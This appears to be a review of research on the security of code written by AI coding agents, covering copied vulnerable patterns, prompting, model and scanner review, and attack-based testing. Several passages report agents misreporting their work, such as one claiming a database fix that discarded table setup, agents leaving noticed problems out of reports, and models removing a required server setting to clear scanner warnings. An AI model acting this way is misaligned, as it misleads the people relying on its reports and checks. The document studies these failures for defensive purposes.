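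*Not All Agents Are Equal* compares agents with people across all kinds of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. It searches the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. The search can't determine whether a pattern is dangerous. The study also corrected a rule that had inflated the count of path traversal about 150-fold.

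*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one security weakness in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests from the same collection, a far higher figure than the other study's. It focused on files where mistakes matter most, and 82% of the weaknesses concerned the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools that a project depends on. None of the other study's eight types of pattern covers the supply chain. Neither study's overall percentage is the share of pull requests that an attacker could exploit.

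How closely people supervise an agent may matter more than whether they use one. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines commits from real users' sessions with coding agents. Semgrep raised 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits, 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together, and 0.12 for commits by people alone. But vibe coders may work on riskier or less mature projects, and many Semgrep warnings are false alarms.

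People who build whole applications this way face a much larger risk, because an entire web application offers many more chances for a mistake than a single bug fix. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public applications that agents had written almost entirely from scratch. They found vulnerabilities in 91% of them, with an average of about six per application.

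Studies of later bugs are more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to cause bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, looked at the last commit to change a file before a bug in it was fixed. AI commits made up a smaller share of these commits than of all commits.

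Both studies cover bugs in general, and a hidden vulnerability may go unfixed for years. Agents may also be given less risky work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI-generated code is concentrated in tests, documentation and routine glue code, while people still write most of the core logic and security settings.

### Tracing vulnerabilities back to AI

A published vulnerability is better evidence than a warning, because somebody has confirmed the flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that it traced to AI tools between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them high or critical. It scanned 46,831 security notices, but only 24% came with a fix it could trace.

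Vibe Security Radar starts from the fix for a vulnerability and searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the flaw. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and uses a language model to check whether that commit caused the vulnerability. Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that this check reduces the number of wrongly identified commits but doesn't eliminate them.

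It also misses any AI code that carries no such sign. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's lead researcher said the true number was probably five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, a program whose developers rely heavily on vibe coding. OpenClaw had more than 300 security notices, but his project could link only about 20 of those notices to AI because the developers had removed most traces of AI tools.

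Signs that an agent worked on a change can also lead readers to attribute a person's code to the agent. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that authors' names in Git are self-declared, and that an instruction file for an agent doesn't prove that the agent wrote the lines in question. Sakib and colleagues found that people had introduced 67.6% of the real passwords and keys that leaked in agent-assisted pull requests, so attributing all of those leaks to agents would be wrong in most cases.

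Even a perfect count of AI-caused vulnerabilities would not give a rate, because nobody knows how much of the code in these projects came from AI. The same tools also remove flaws. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a command injection risk that GitHub Copilot introduced in the network tool hysteria2 and a developer later removed with Copilot's help.

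## How existing code shapes new code

Agents can introduce vulnerabilities by copying vulnerable code from a project. Sun and colleagues measured this effect by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly and changing only the security of similar code nearby.

Simpler tools already had this problem. Pearce and colleagues found that adding a secure or vulnerable example to the prompt changed the security of Copilot's suggestions. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) describes how editors that predict a programmer's next edit can similarly pick up insecure patterns from recent edits. A coding agent also chooses which files to read, so its user may not know which code it copied.

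### Web services with unrelated neighbours

In the more controlled of their two experiments, Sun and colleagues asked agents to write 24 web services from specifications, each in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. Each new service went into a folder beside up to five finished ones. The finished services were open to at least one of the same kinds of attack, such as SQL injection or path traversal. The new service didn't use the finished ones, and the request didn't mention them.

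The secure and vulnerable versions of each neighbour had to behave identically in ordinary use. Two language models wrote 20 candidates for each neighbour, and the researchers picked the one that failed the fewest functional tests and repaired it. They prepared a patch for each kind of flaw so they could add or remove each flaw separately. For each flaw and framework, they wrote one patch by hand, then used Claude Code to adapt it to the other services. They read every change to check that it removed the flaw itself and didn't just block the attacks in the tests.

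Finally, they ran the functional and security tests on every version. Some flaws kept the tests from detecting others. In one service, for example, the test for poorly protected credentials found nothing when a missing access check already exposed the data.

Each agent attempted every task three times under each condition. This table shows the change in joint pass rate, in percentage points, compared with writing the service without neighbours. Claude Opus 5's gain and GPT-5.6 Sol's loss are calculated from the other published figures.

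| Model | Vulnerable neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

These effects are small. A loss of 3.4 points is about 10 of an agent's 288 attempts, and the margin of error for one agent's change could be as large as 8 points. The average gap of 7.8 points is more convincing because it combines all three agents' attempts, which reduces the margin to about 5 points. Any effect from the neighbours is notable, since the agents had no need to look at them.

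### Similar code in real projects

The other experiment used CyberGym, a collection of known memory errors in C and C++ projects, each with the developers' fix and a proof of concept. Sun and colleagues looked for errors in code that had a close counterpart elsewhere in the same project:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| In CyberGym | 1,507 |
| The fix changes a single function | 804 |
| Text matching finds similar code elsewhere in the project | 253 |
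| Reviewed by hand | about 50 |
| Used in the experiment | 20 |

For each of the 20, they deleted the code around the flaw and wrote a short description of what was missing, without mentioning the risk. They then prepared two versions of the project, one with mostly secure counterparts and one with mostly vulnerable ones. They used the original project unchanged for whichever version it was closer to, and edited the counterparts by hand to make the other.

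To check that these edits didn't affect the flaw, they built each version of the project twice, once with the old vulnerable code in the gap and once with the developers' fix. The proof of concept crashed both versions with the vulnerable code and neither with the fix.

Five agents attempted each task five times. Every agent did worse when the similar code was vulnerable. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, with a range of 25.0 to 49.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

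Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger here because an agent has to study the surrounding code to fill the gap, whereas it can ignore a neighbouring web service. Task selection probably matters too. Text matching found no close counterpart for 551 of the 804 candidate vulnerabilities, so the 35-point difference applies to code with a close counterpart nearby, not to every change in a C project.

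### A missing length check

One of the 20 pairs comes from OpenSC, software for using smart cards. OpenSC stores the location of each file on a card as a path with a fixed maximum length. The agent had to write code that creates the path for a new file by adding the file's two-byte number to the path of its parent folder. Another part of the project already did this for a different type of card. The secure version of that code looked roughly like this:

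```
path = path of the parent folder
if length(path) >= MAXIMUM - 2:
    report "Wrong path length" and stop
append the file's two-byte number to path
while a file with this path exists:
    add 1 to the number and update the path
```

The vulnerable version lacks the two lines that check the length. If the parent's path already fills the available space, the program writes the new bytes past the end and overwrites other data in memory.

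GPT-5.6 Sol found this code in both versions of the project and copied it. In one version, the code had the check, and the agent copied that too, including the error message. The proof of concept then did no harm. In the other version, the check was missing, and the proof of concept crashed the program. The agent didn't mention the path's length in any of its messages in the two published records. It worked the same way both times, so the security of its code depended on the code it copied.

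The experiment could count faulty code as a success, because the researchers treated a C or C++ edit as working if the project built. They used this standard because their short descriptions didn't specify every detail. Even the secure OpenSC code in this example is slightly too strict, since it rejects a path that would exactly fit. Counting such mistakes as successes could raise the success rates in both versions of a project, and it's unclear whether this widens or narrows the gap.

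The size of the gap is also uncertain because there are only 20 pairs, 16 of them from three projects. If vulnerable surrounding code made GPT-5.6 Sol fail every time in about half of the pairs and had no effect in the others, the margin of error on its 49-point drop would be more than 20 points. The five agents all worked on the same pairs, so their agreement doesn't remove this uncertainty.

### Telling agents to copy or to be careful

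Programmers often ask an agent to match the style of a project. Sun and colleagues tested this instruction, a warning to be careful when using existing code and not to bring in bugs from it, and a general reminder to follow good security practice. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and vulnerable surroundings changed as follows:

| Instruction | Gap across the five agents |
|---|---|
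| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking for a consistent style made every agent more sensitive to the code around it. The instruction had the same effect with the web services, where it raised GLM 5.3's loss from vulnerable neighbours from 4.5 to 9.0 points and increased the benefit of secure neighbours. With this instruction, five neighbours had a stronger effect than one, whether they were secure or vulnerable.

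The warning about existing code had mixed results for web services. With it, Claude Opus 5 did as well beside vulnerable code as it did alone, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. All three agents also gained less from secure code nearby than when following the project's style. The warning seems to make agents copy less in general, without helping them choose what is safe to copy.

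The security reminder raised the success rate of all three agents even without neighbours. With the reminder, secure neighbours added little, perhaps because the agents already included the protections found in those neighbours. In the C and C++ projects, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 100% with secure neighbours but only to 68% with vulnerable ones.

### Agents copy particular patterns

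Vulnerable neighbours might make new code less secure because the agent copies their specific flaws, or because seeing careless code makes it less careful in general. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues used neighbours whose kinds of flaw did not apply to the new service. These flaws had little effect on security, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it, even when the agent was told to follow the neighbours' style.

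In further tests, the neighbours had only one kind of flaw, and the new services mainly gained flaws of that kind. The largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. These results suggest that agents copy particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless.

Agents also copy harmless choices. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small web service, using six details that a programmer could write in two equally correct ways, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, four agents made the same choice as one another in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other option, they switched to it in 359 of 360 runs.

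The agents' choice depended heavily on which files contained the examples. The new function dealt with tasks, and the service also had code for projects. When the three existing task files used one option and the project files used the other, the agents followed the task files in about 96% of runs. In the OpenSC example, the agent followed similar code for a different type of card, possibly because no closer example contradicted it. In a project with both secure and vulnerable examples, the result may depend on which ones seem most relevant to the new code, though neither study tested this.

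When a written rule named the required option, the agent followed the rule instead of the existing code in 59 of 60 runs. This worked much better than the general warnings in the ETH Zurich experiment, probably because the rule specified exactly what to write, while a warning not to copy bugs works only if the agent can recognise them.

### Naming a flaw when asked

Agents can often recognise these bugs afterwards. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ edits from three agents and continued each conversation in two separate copies. In one copy they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In the other they asked why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agents' original final messages had warned users about the flaw, this time for all five agents:

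| Model | Named the flaw in a review | Said it had followed similar vulnerable code | Warned the user without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | not tested | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 0% |

A review counted only if it named the specific flaw the task tested for. But all the reviewed code was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code when they judge whether it meets its requirements. A reviewer that lists many doubtful problems is more likely to include the real one, but someone then has to check them all.

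Older models could also find many of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models, including GPT-4o, identified 70 of 89 flaws in code they had written. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that newer models are worse at reviewing their own code.

### Knowledge, attention or priority

An agent might write a flaw because it doesn't know the danger, doesn't think of it while writing, or notices it but puts consistency first. Given the reviews, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the flaws, though it may explain some of the 24% to 36% that the agents failed to name.

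In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between knowing a rule and applying it. They tested models with 6,382 questions about secure programming and then tested the code the models wrote. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to write more secure code. But models often failed to apply rules they understood, or applied them in a way that left the program open to attack.

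Models' internal activity also provides some evidence. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) compared this activity on secure and insecure versions of the same code, and used the average difference to build a measure that could be tracked as a model wrote. The measure dropped, for example, where a model used the weak hash MD5 to store a password. The paper concludes that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. However, the models were older and fairly small, and the measure may only show that the code resembles known bad examples. It doesn't show that a model considered an attack and then ignored it.

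Sun and colleagues argue that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. Showing this would require evidence that an agent noticed the danger before it copied the code. The reviews can't provide that evidence, because asking an agent about bugs draws its attention to them. The lack of warnings is also inconclusive, since an agent that hasn't noticed a flaw can't warn about it.

Lack of attention fits the results better. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 11 models resolved 60.7% of tasks on average but prevented defects that the request didn't mention in only 14.8%. The defects included ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, so the models' difficulty anticipating problems seems to extend beyond security.

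An agent can also read a mistake without noticing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that approved a flawed mathematical proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. The paper's tentative interpretation is that the models recognised a familiar argument and did not check what was written. An agent copying familiar code could overlook a missing length check in the same way. Asking the agent, before it writes anything, whether the neighbouring code is safe would better test what it notices.

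Agents also leave things they noticed out of their reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about their own work, while a language model that read only their reports to the user could answer 52.0%. In one case, an agent working on Django discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for certain kinds of account, but its progress reports did not explain when this would happen. Some of the missing security warnings may also be about problems the agent noticed but didn't report, so the absence of a warning isn't good evidence that the code is safe.

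### Whether to believe the explanation

According to about three quarters of the explanations, the agent had followed similar vulnerable code. Such explanations are not reliable evidence by themselves. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have fixed a database, although its new code discarded every command meant to set up the tables.

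Models can also be wrong about what would change their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their judgment of a text by editing it just enough to change that judgment. Larger models did this more reliably, but the researchers conclude that such explanations still need checking.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If an agent says it followed nearby code, changing that code should change what it writes. The ETH Zurich experiment made this change, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of attempts in secure surroundings and 58% in vulnerable ones. About five in six of its failures in vulnerable surroundings were therefore due to the code around the gap. The researchers didn't question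 this model, but the proportion is close to the 76.5% of other agents' explanations that mentioned such code.

The explanations are therefore credible evidence of what the agents copied, but much weaker evidence of why the agents didn't check it. An agent can correctly report that it followed a pattern even if it never assessed the risk.

### Whether flaws build up over time

Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become an example for the next change, so a project's security may steadily decline. They studied only one edit at a time and did not test this.

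Copying alone doesn't have to cause an endless decline. Take GPT-5.6 Sol's results and suppose that its success rises evenly with s, the share of similar code that is secure:

```
chance that new code is secure  =  0.42 + 0.49 × s
```

If all the similar code is secure, 91% of the new code will be too, and if none of it is, 42% still will be. The secure share, s, therefore falls from 100% or rises from 0% until it settles where s = 0.42 + 0.49 × s, at about 82%. Copying makes the project less secure in the long run than the initial 91% suggests. The real outcome could be better if people fix flaws, or worse if agents copy vulnerable examples more readily than secure ones. Even with a stable share, the number of flaws would grow as the project grew.

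Studies of repeated editing find that security gets worse, but not necessarily through copying. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, without human review, using each of four kinds of request. The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

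Requests for new features led to 158 flaws, compared with 38 for requests for better security. The programs also became more complex, and those that grew more complex tended to have more flaws, so part of the increase in flaws may come from having more code that can go wrong. GPT-4o is also much older than the agents in the ETH Zurich experiment.

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports that the share of correct and secure code fell by 20–27% when models worked over several turns, and fell further with more turns. Longer input alone didn't explain the drop. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and in 77% of runs complexity became more concentrated in parts of the code. The benchmark didn't measure security, but code like this is harder to review.

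Projects can also become less secure when a fix isn't applied everywhere it's needed. In their audit of vibe-coded applications, Deng and colleagues attributed 110 vulnerabilities (9.3% of the total) to security changes that agents had not carried through the rest of the program. In some cases, an agent added a protection to new code but left older code without it. The vulnerable older code can then be copied in later edits.

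*SWE-chat*, a study of real coding sessions, found that both vibe-coded commits and commits by people alone added more static analysis warnings than they removed. Vibe-coded commits removed 0.08 warnings per 1,000 lines, about a sixth of the number they added. Commits by people alone removed 0.04, about a third of the number they added. Warnings therefore built up much faster with vibe coding, but the study doesn't show whether existing code caused the new ones.

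Repairing a flaw doesn't teach an agent to avoid it next time. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) showed three agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. All three agents ran the same Qwen model, so other models may behave differently.

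Keeping the repair in the conversation cut the rate of new flaws from 36.7% to 13.9% on close variants of the same problem, but did not reduce it on different problems with the same type of flaw. The later tasks were separate exercises. In a real project, the repaired code would still be there for the agent to find and copy, which could help, but this experiment did not measure that.

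## Instructing an agent and reviewing its edit

Because agents copy the code they find in a project, delegating a change safely starts before the agent writes anything.

### Preparing the project and the policy

The first step is to find code that does something similar to the planned change and fix any flaws in it. Experiments by Sun and colleagues support this fairly directly, especially for C and C++ projects, where the surrounding code had the largest effect.

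An agent could do this search in a separate session by listing the most similar code and checking it for flaws. This suggestion is an inference from the finding that agents could often name the flaws in their own code when asked. The researchers did not test them on other people's code before an edit.

The next step is to write down the security policy, meaning the rules that an agent can't work out from the code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* found that agents almost never protected private data or restricted which addresses a server may contact, even when the request asked for secure code. A policy should cover who may use the feature, what input it should refuse, what data it must keep private and what it may connect to. For three features that agents got wrong in earlier examples, it might look like this:

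| Feature | Too general | Specific enough to follow and test |
|---|---|---|
| Install an AI model from an address | Handle addresses securely | Read only files inside the models folder, even through a symbolic link |
| Add settings that include a password | Protect sensitive data | Never print the password in debugging output or component lists |
| Keep visitors logged in | Manage sessions safely | Refuse any session older than its maximum age |

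Benchmarks deliberately leave out such statements, so it is also an inference that the statements make agents' code more secure. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues. The agents they tested nearly always followed a written rule over the surrounding code, but those rules concerned harmless formatting choices.

### Asking for secure code

A general request for security is cheap and can help a lot. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, researchers reran four models on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence, which asked for code that works while being "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

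| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 28% → 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 24% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 25% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 24% → 27% |

The first three models each produced at least 70 more working, secure edits, and their functional pass rates barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced only five more such edits.

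More specific hints helped much less on SusVibes. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent with two additions to the request. The first listed every kind of weakness in the benchmark and required the agent to choose the most relevant ones before writing code. The second named the actual weakness that the task tested for.

| Request | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
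|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder, and the agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder, and the request names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The hints added only five or six working, secure features out of 186, which could be chance. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it also completed 13 fewer features. The researchers suggest that it focused so much on security that it neglected other requirements.

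The agent chose about seven kinds of weakness per task, although most tasks tested for only one. Across the solutions that worked but were vulnerable, its lists included 56% of the weaknesses that the tasks tested for, so it often named a weakness and then introduced it anyway. After naming a category such as "information leak through timing", the agent still has to work out where the leak could occur and how to prevent it.

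The two experiments also had different baselines. The SusVibes request already told the agent to follow good security practice, so that experiment measured what a hint adds to a reminder, while LSCBench measured the effect of the reminder itself. The different baselines probably explain much of the difference in results, but the models differ too. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result shows that even some newer models gain little from a reminder. Running the same models with and without the reminder on both benchmarks would separate these explanations.

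A longer list of general advice isn't necessarily better. When Wang and colleagues gave older models five general rules for secure coding in the RealSec-bench experiments, some models improved, while others wrote code that no longer compiled.

The evidence supports adding the one-sentence reminder and the specific policy, then checking that the feature still works. Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to deliver a working, secure edit in more than half of the tasks, which is a reason not to trust the result.

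### Which feedback improves the code

After the edit, the programmer can ask a model to review it, run a scanner or attack the program. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* compares four kinds of feedback on 119 short tasks from a benchmark called CWEval. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a solution to each task and revised it over five rounds. The researchers then compared the improvement that each kind of feedback indicated with the improvement on hidden tests of function and security:

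| Source of feedback | Change in share it judged secure | Change in joint pass rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run on the program, with a separate check of what happened | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analysis tool | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model that read the source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Security tests in which a model also wrote the expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

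After five rounds of revision, the model that read the source code approved many more programs, but the hidden tests showed that the programs were no safer overall. A programmer who kept asking for changes until such a reviewer approved could become more confident in code that was no more secure.

In the same paper, CodeQL missed 66% of vulnerable cases and wrongly flagged 18% of secure ones. GPT-5.2, reading the source code, missed 28% and wrongly flagged 50%.

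These error rates allow a rough estimate of how reliable a clean report is. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 working features, of which 580 are vulnerable, which is about the share for Claude Fable 5.1 on SusVibes.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable features it approves | Secure features it approves | Vulnerable share of approved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 420 | 58% |
| CodeQL | 385 | 345 | 53% |
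| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 163 | 208 | 44% |

The model catches most of the vulnerable features but also rejects half of the secure ones, so its approval is weaker evidence that a feature is secure than you would expect from its detection rate alone. The calculation applies error rates from short programs to features in large projects, where the rates may be quite different.

### Review by the same model

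A model can review its own work immediately, but the results vary widely. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested self-review in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. The model criticised and rewrote its own program for up to five rounds, without a scanner.

On one set of Python tasks, self-review raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's joint pass rate by 11.0 points. It made no difference for a small Qwen2.5 model and lowered the rate for a larger one by 9.1 points, because the share of the larger model's programs that worked fell from 83% to 58%. Self-review can therefore break working code, so the functional tests need to run again afterwards.

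The wording of the review prompt might help. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a prompt that tells an agent to assume its patch is wrong "until you prove otherwise". The agent must work out the correct result from the request before looking at what its code returns. Otherwise it may accept the program's current behaviour as correct.

That prompt is for finding ordinary bugs. A security version could ask the agent to start from the written policy, list what an attacker must not be able to do, and then try each one. This adaptation is an inference and has not been tested.

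Another option is to give the review to a new session. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a fresh agent audits C code with static analysis, sanitizers and debugging tools, and rates each problem it finds as high, medium or low severity. The coding agent makes repairs, and the program then goes through testing and another audit. A fresh agent may be less likely to repeat the coding agent's assumptions, though that is a guess.

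### Review by a second model

Reviewing a change with a different model has stronger evidence behind it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* tested eight agents on 265 real changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability or failed to remove one. The changes came from nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewers could read the whole project and received credit only if they explained the cause of the flaw. These are the results for seven of them:

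| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Average cost per review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 minutes |

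The differences among the top four could be due to chance, but the most expensive costs eleven times as much as the cheapest. Each listed the vulnerability first in its report in only about half of the tasks, so the programmer has to read the whole report.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer pointed to a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to the data transfer program curl could leave a request using memory that the program had already released. Four agents reported that the program never released the memory. A programmer who fixed the reported problem could easily leave the real one in place. It therefore makes sense to ask the reviewer which input triggers the flaw and which operation goes wrong, then check both by running the program.

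Reviewers found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory errors. They found about 70% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. This is another reason to be wary of broad edits, besides their association with vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes.

Using several reviewers helps up to a point. The three best reviewers together found about 90% of the vulnerabilities, but all eight missed the same 23. Products designed for security review had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities than the same model in ordinary Codex, at about five times the cost. On the tasks it completed, Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 percentage points more than Claude Opus 5.5 alone, at about ten times the typical cost.

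The study doesn't measure false alarms. When the reviewers examined versions with the vulnerability fixed, the top four reported only 4% to 14% fewer problems. Some of the remaining reports may describe other real flaws, but somebody has to read them all. The changes came from the history of existing projects, so reviewers may do better or worse on agents' edits.

In 44.0% of LSCBench's tasks, at least one of six models secured the code. Perfect selection among the models' edits would achieve that figure, but *Last Secure Code Benchmark* did not test any reviewer, so the result is not evidence that adding a second reviewer helps.

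With the one-sentence reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol alone delivered 208 working, secure edits. Perfect selection among the edits all six models made without the reminder would have yielded 198.

### Scanning before and after

A static analysis tool is easiest to use if the programmer scans the project before and after the edit, then reads only the new warnings. This separates the agent's possible mistakes from old ones, but a person or another model still has to judge each warning. Wang and colleagues checked 89 CodeQL warnings and found that 44.9% were correct. After several models discussed each warning and another decided whether to keep it, 81.7% of the remaining warnings were correct, and only 2% of the real flaws had been discarded.

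Sending warnings straight back to the coding model is riskier. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method that runs the scanner Semgrep after each new line of code. If Semgrep raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a suggested remedy to the request, and lets the model continue. The researchers compared this with self-review and with a method that repairs the finished program using reports from the scanner Bandit. These are DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's results on RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag their solutions:

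| Method | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure | Text generated, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 time |
| Semgrep warnings while writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| Repairs based on Bandit reports | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| Self-review without a scanner | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

All three methods produced more secure programs but broke some that had worked. Self-review did nearly as well as the scanners, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another chance to improve its code. Neither of the two Qwen2.5 models gained significantly from any method. The security scores are approximate, because a language model assigned them, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

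Missed vulnerabilities are the bigger problem with scanners. On another set of tasks, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. On RiskyPy they flagged far more, but 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were judged secure.

Models can also follow a warning when they shouldn't. Some tasks required a web server to accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. Despite instructions to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, so other machines could no longer reach the server. Attacks also failed, which could look like better security if nobody checked whether the server still worked.

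A programmer should investigate each new warning rather than ask an agent to bring the number of warnings to zero. On RiskyPy, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but it significantly increased the share of working, secure programs in only two.

### Attacking the running program

The most successful method in the CWEval comparison, called FALCON, divides the work so that no model has to judge security from source code alone:

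1. A model writes small scripts that attack the functions an edit has changed. The scripts don't state what should happen.
2. The system rejects scripts that fake a result, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack.
3. It runs the remaining scripts and records what the program does, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs.
4. Fixed rules look for crashes and signs of a successful attack. A language model judges only the unclear cases.
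5. If an attack succeeds, the coding agent receives the script and the recorded behaviour and tries to repair the code.

Step 4 is very accurate when the attack is already known. With GPT-5.2 judging the unclear cases, it missed 0.2% of vulnerable cases and wrongly flagged 2.7% of secure ones. It cost about a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5.2 read the source code.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* also tests FALCON inside agents working on SusVibes tasks. Averaged over three scaffolds, GPT-5.4's joint pass rate rose from 20.3% to 25.3% and its functional pass rate from 68.8% to 71.0%. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 4.8 points in joint pass rate, with no drop in functional pass rate. These results are the best direct evidence that a review step can make agents' edits to real projects safer.

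The gain is still much smaller than the 25 points on short tasks, and most working features remained vulnerable. One likely reason is that the same model wrote both the code and the attacks, so it may have missed the same dangers in both. Stating the policy could also help here, because the model can use each rule to devise an attack.

A programmer can apply the same idea without this system by turning each policy rule into a security test. The test should fail on code that lacks the protection and pass on code that has it. If the agent's code already has the protection, the programmer can temporarily remove it to see whether the test detects the flaw. Benchmark builders check their tests this way too.

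### Deciding whether to accept a patch

A SusVibes task from buildbot, a program that automatically builds and tests software, shows how these steps fit together. SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, had to write the code that redirects visitors to another page after they log in or out of buildbot's website.

A web server redirects a visitor by sending an address in a line of its response called the Location header. A visitor's request can influence that address. The agent copied it into the header unchanged, while buildbot's developers remove any line break and everything after it:

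```
Agent's version:    Location: [address as received]
Developers' fix:    Location: [address up to the first line break]
```

Each header in a web response has its own line, so an attacker can create a link whose address contains a hidden line break followed by a command to set a cookie. Zhao and colleagues explain that the attacker can use this to choose a victim's session identifier. If another application on the same domain accepts this identifier and the victim then logs in to it, the attacker can use the same session with the victim's permissions.

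Suppose a programmer receives this patch and does not yet know about the flaw. The results below are invented for illustration, except that the missing protection is real:

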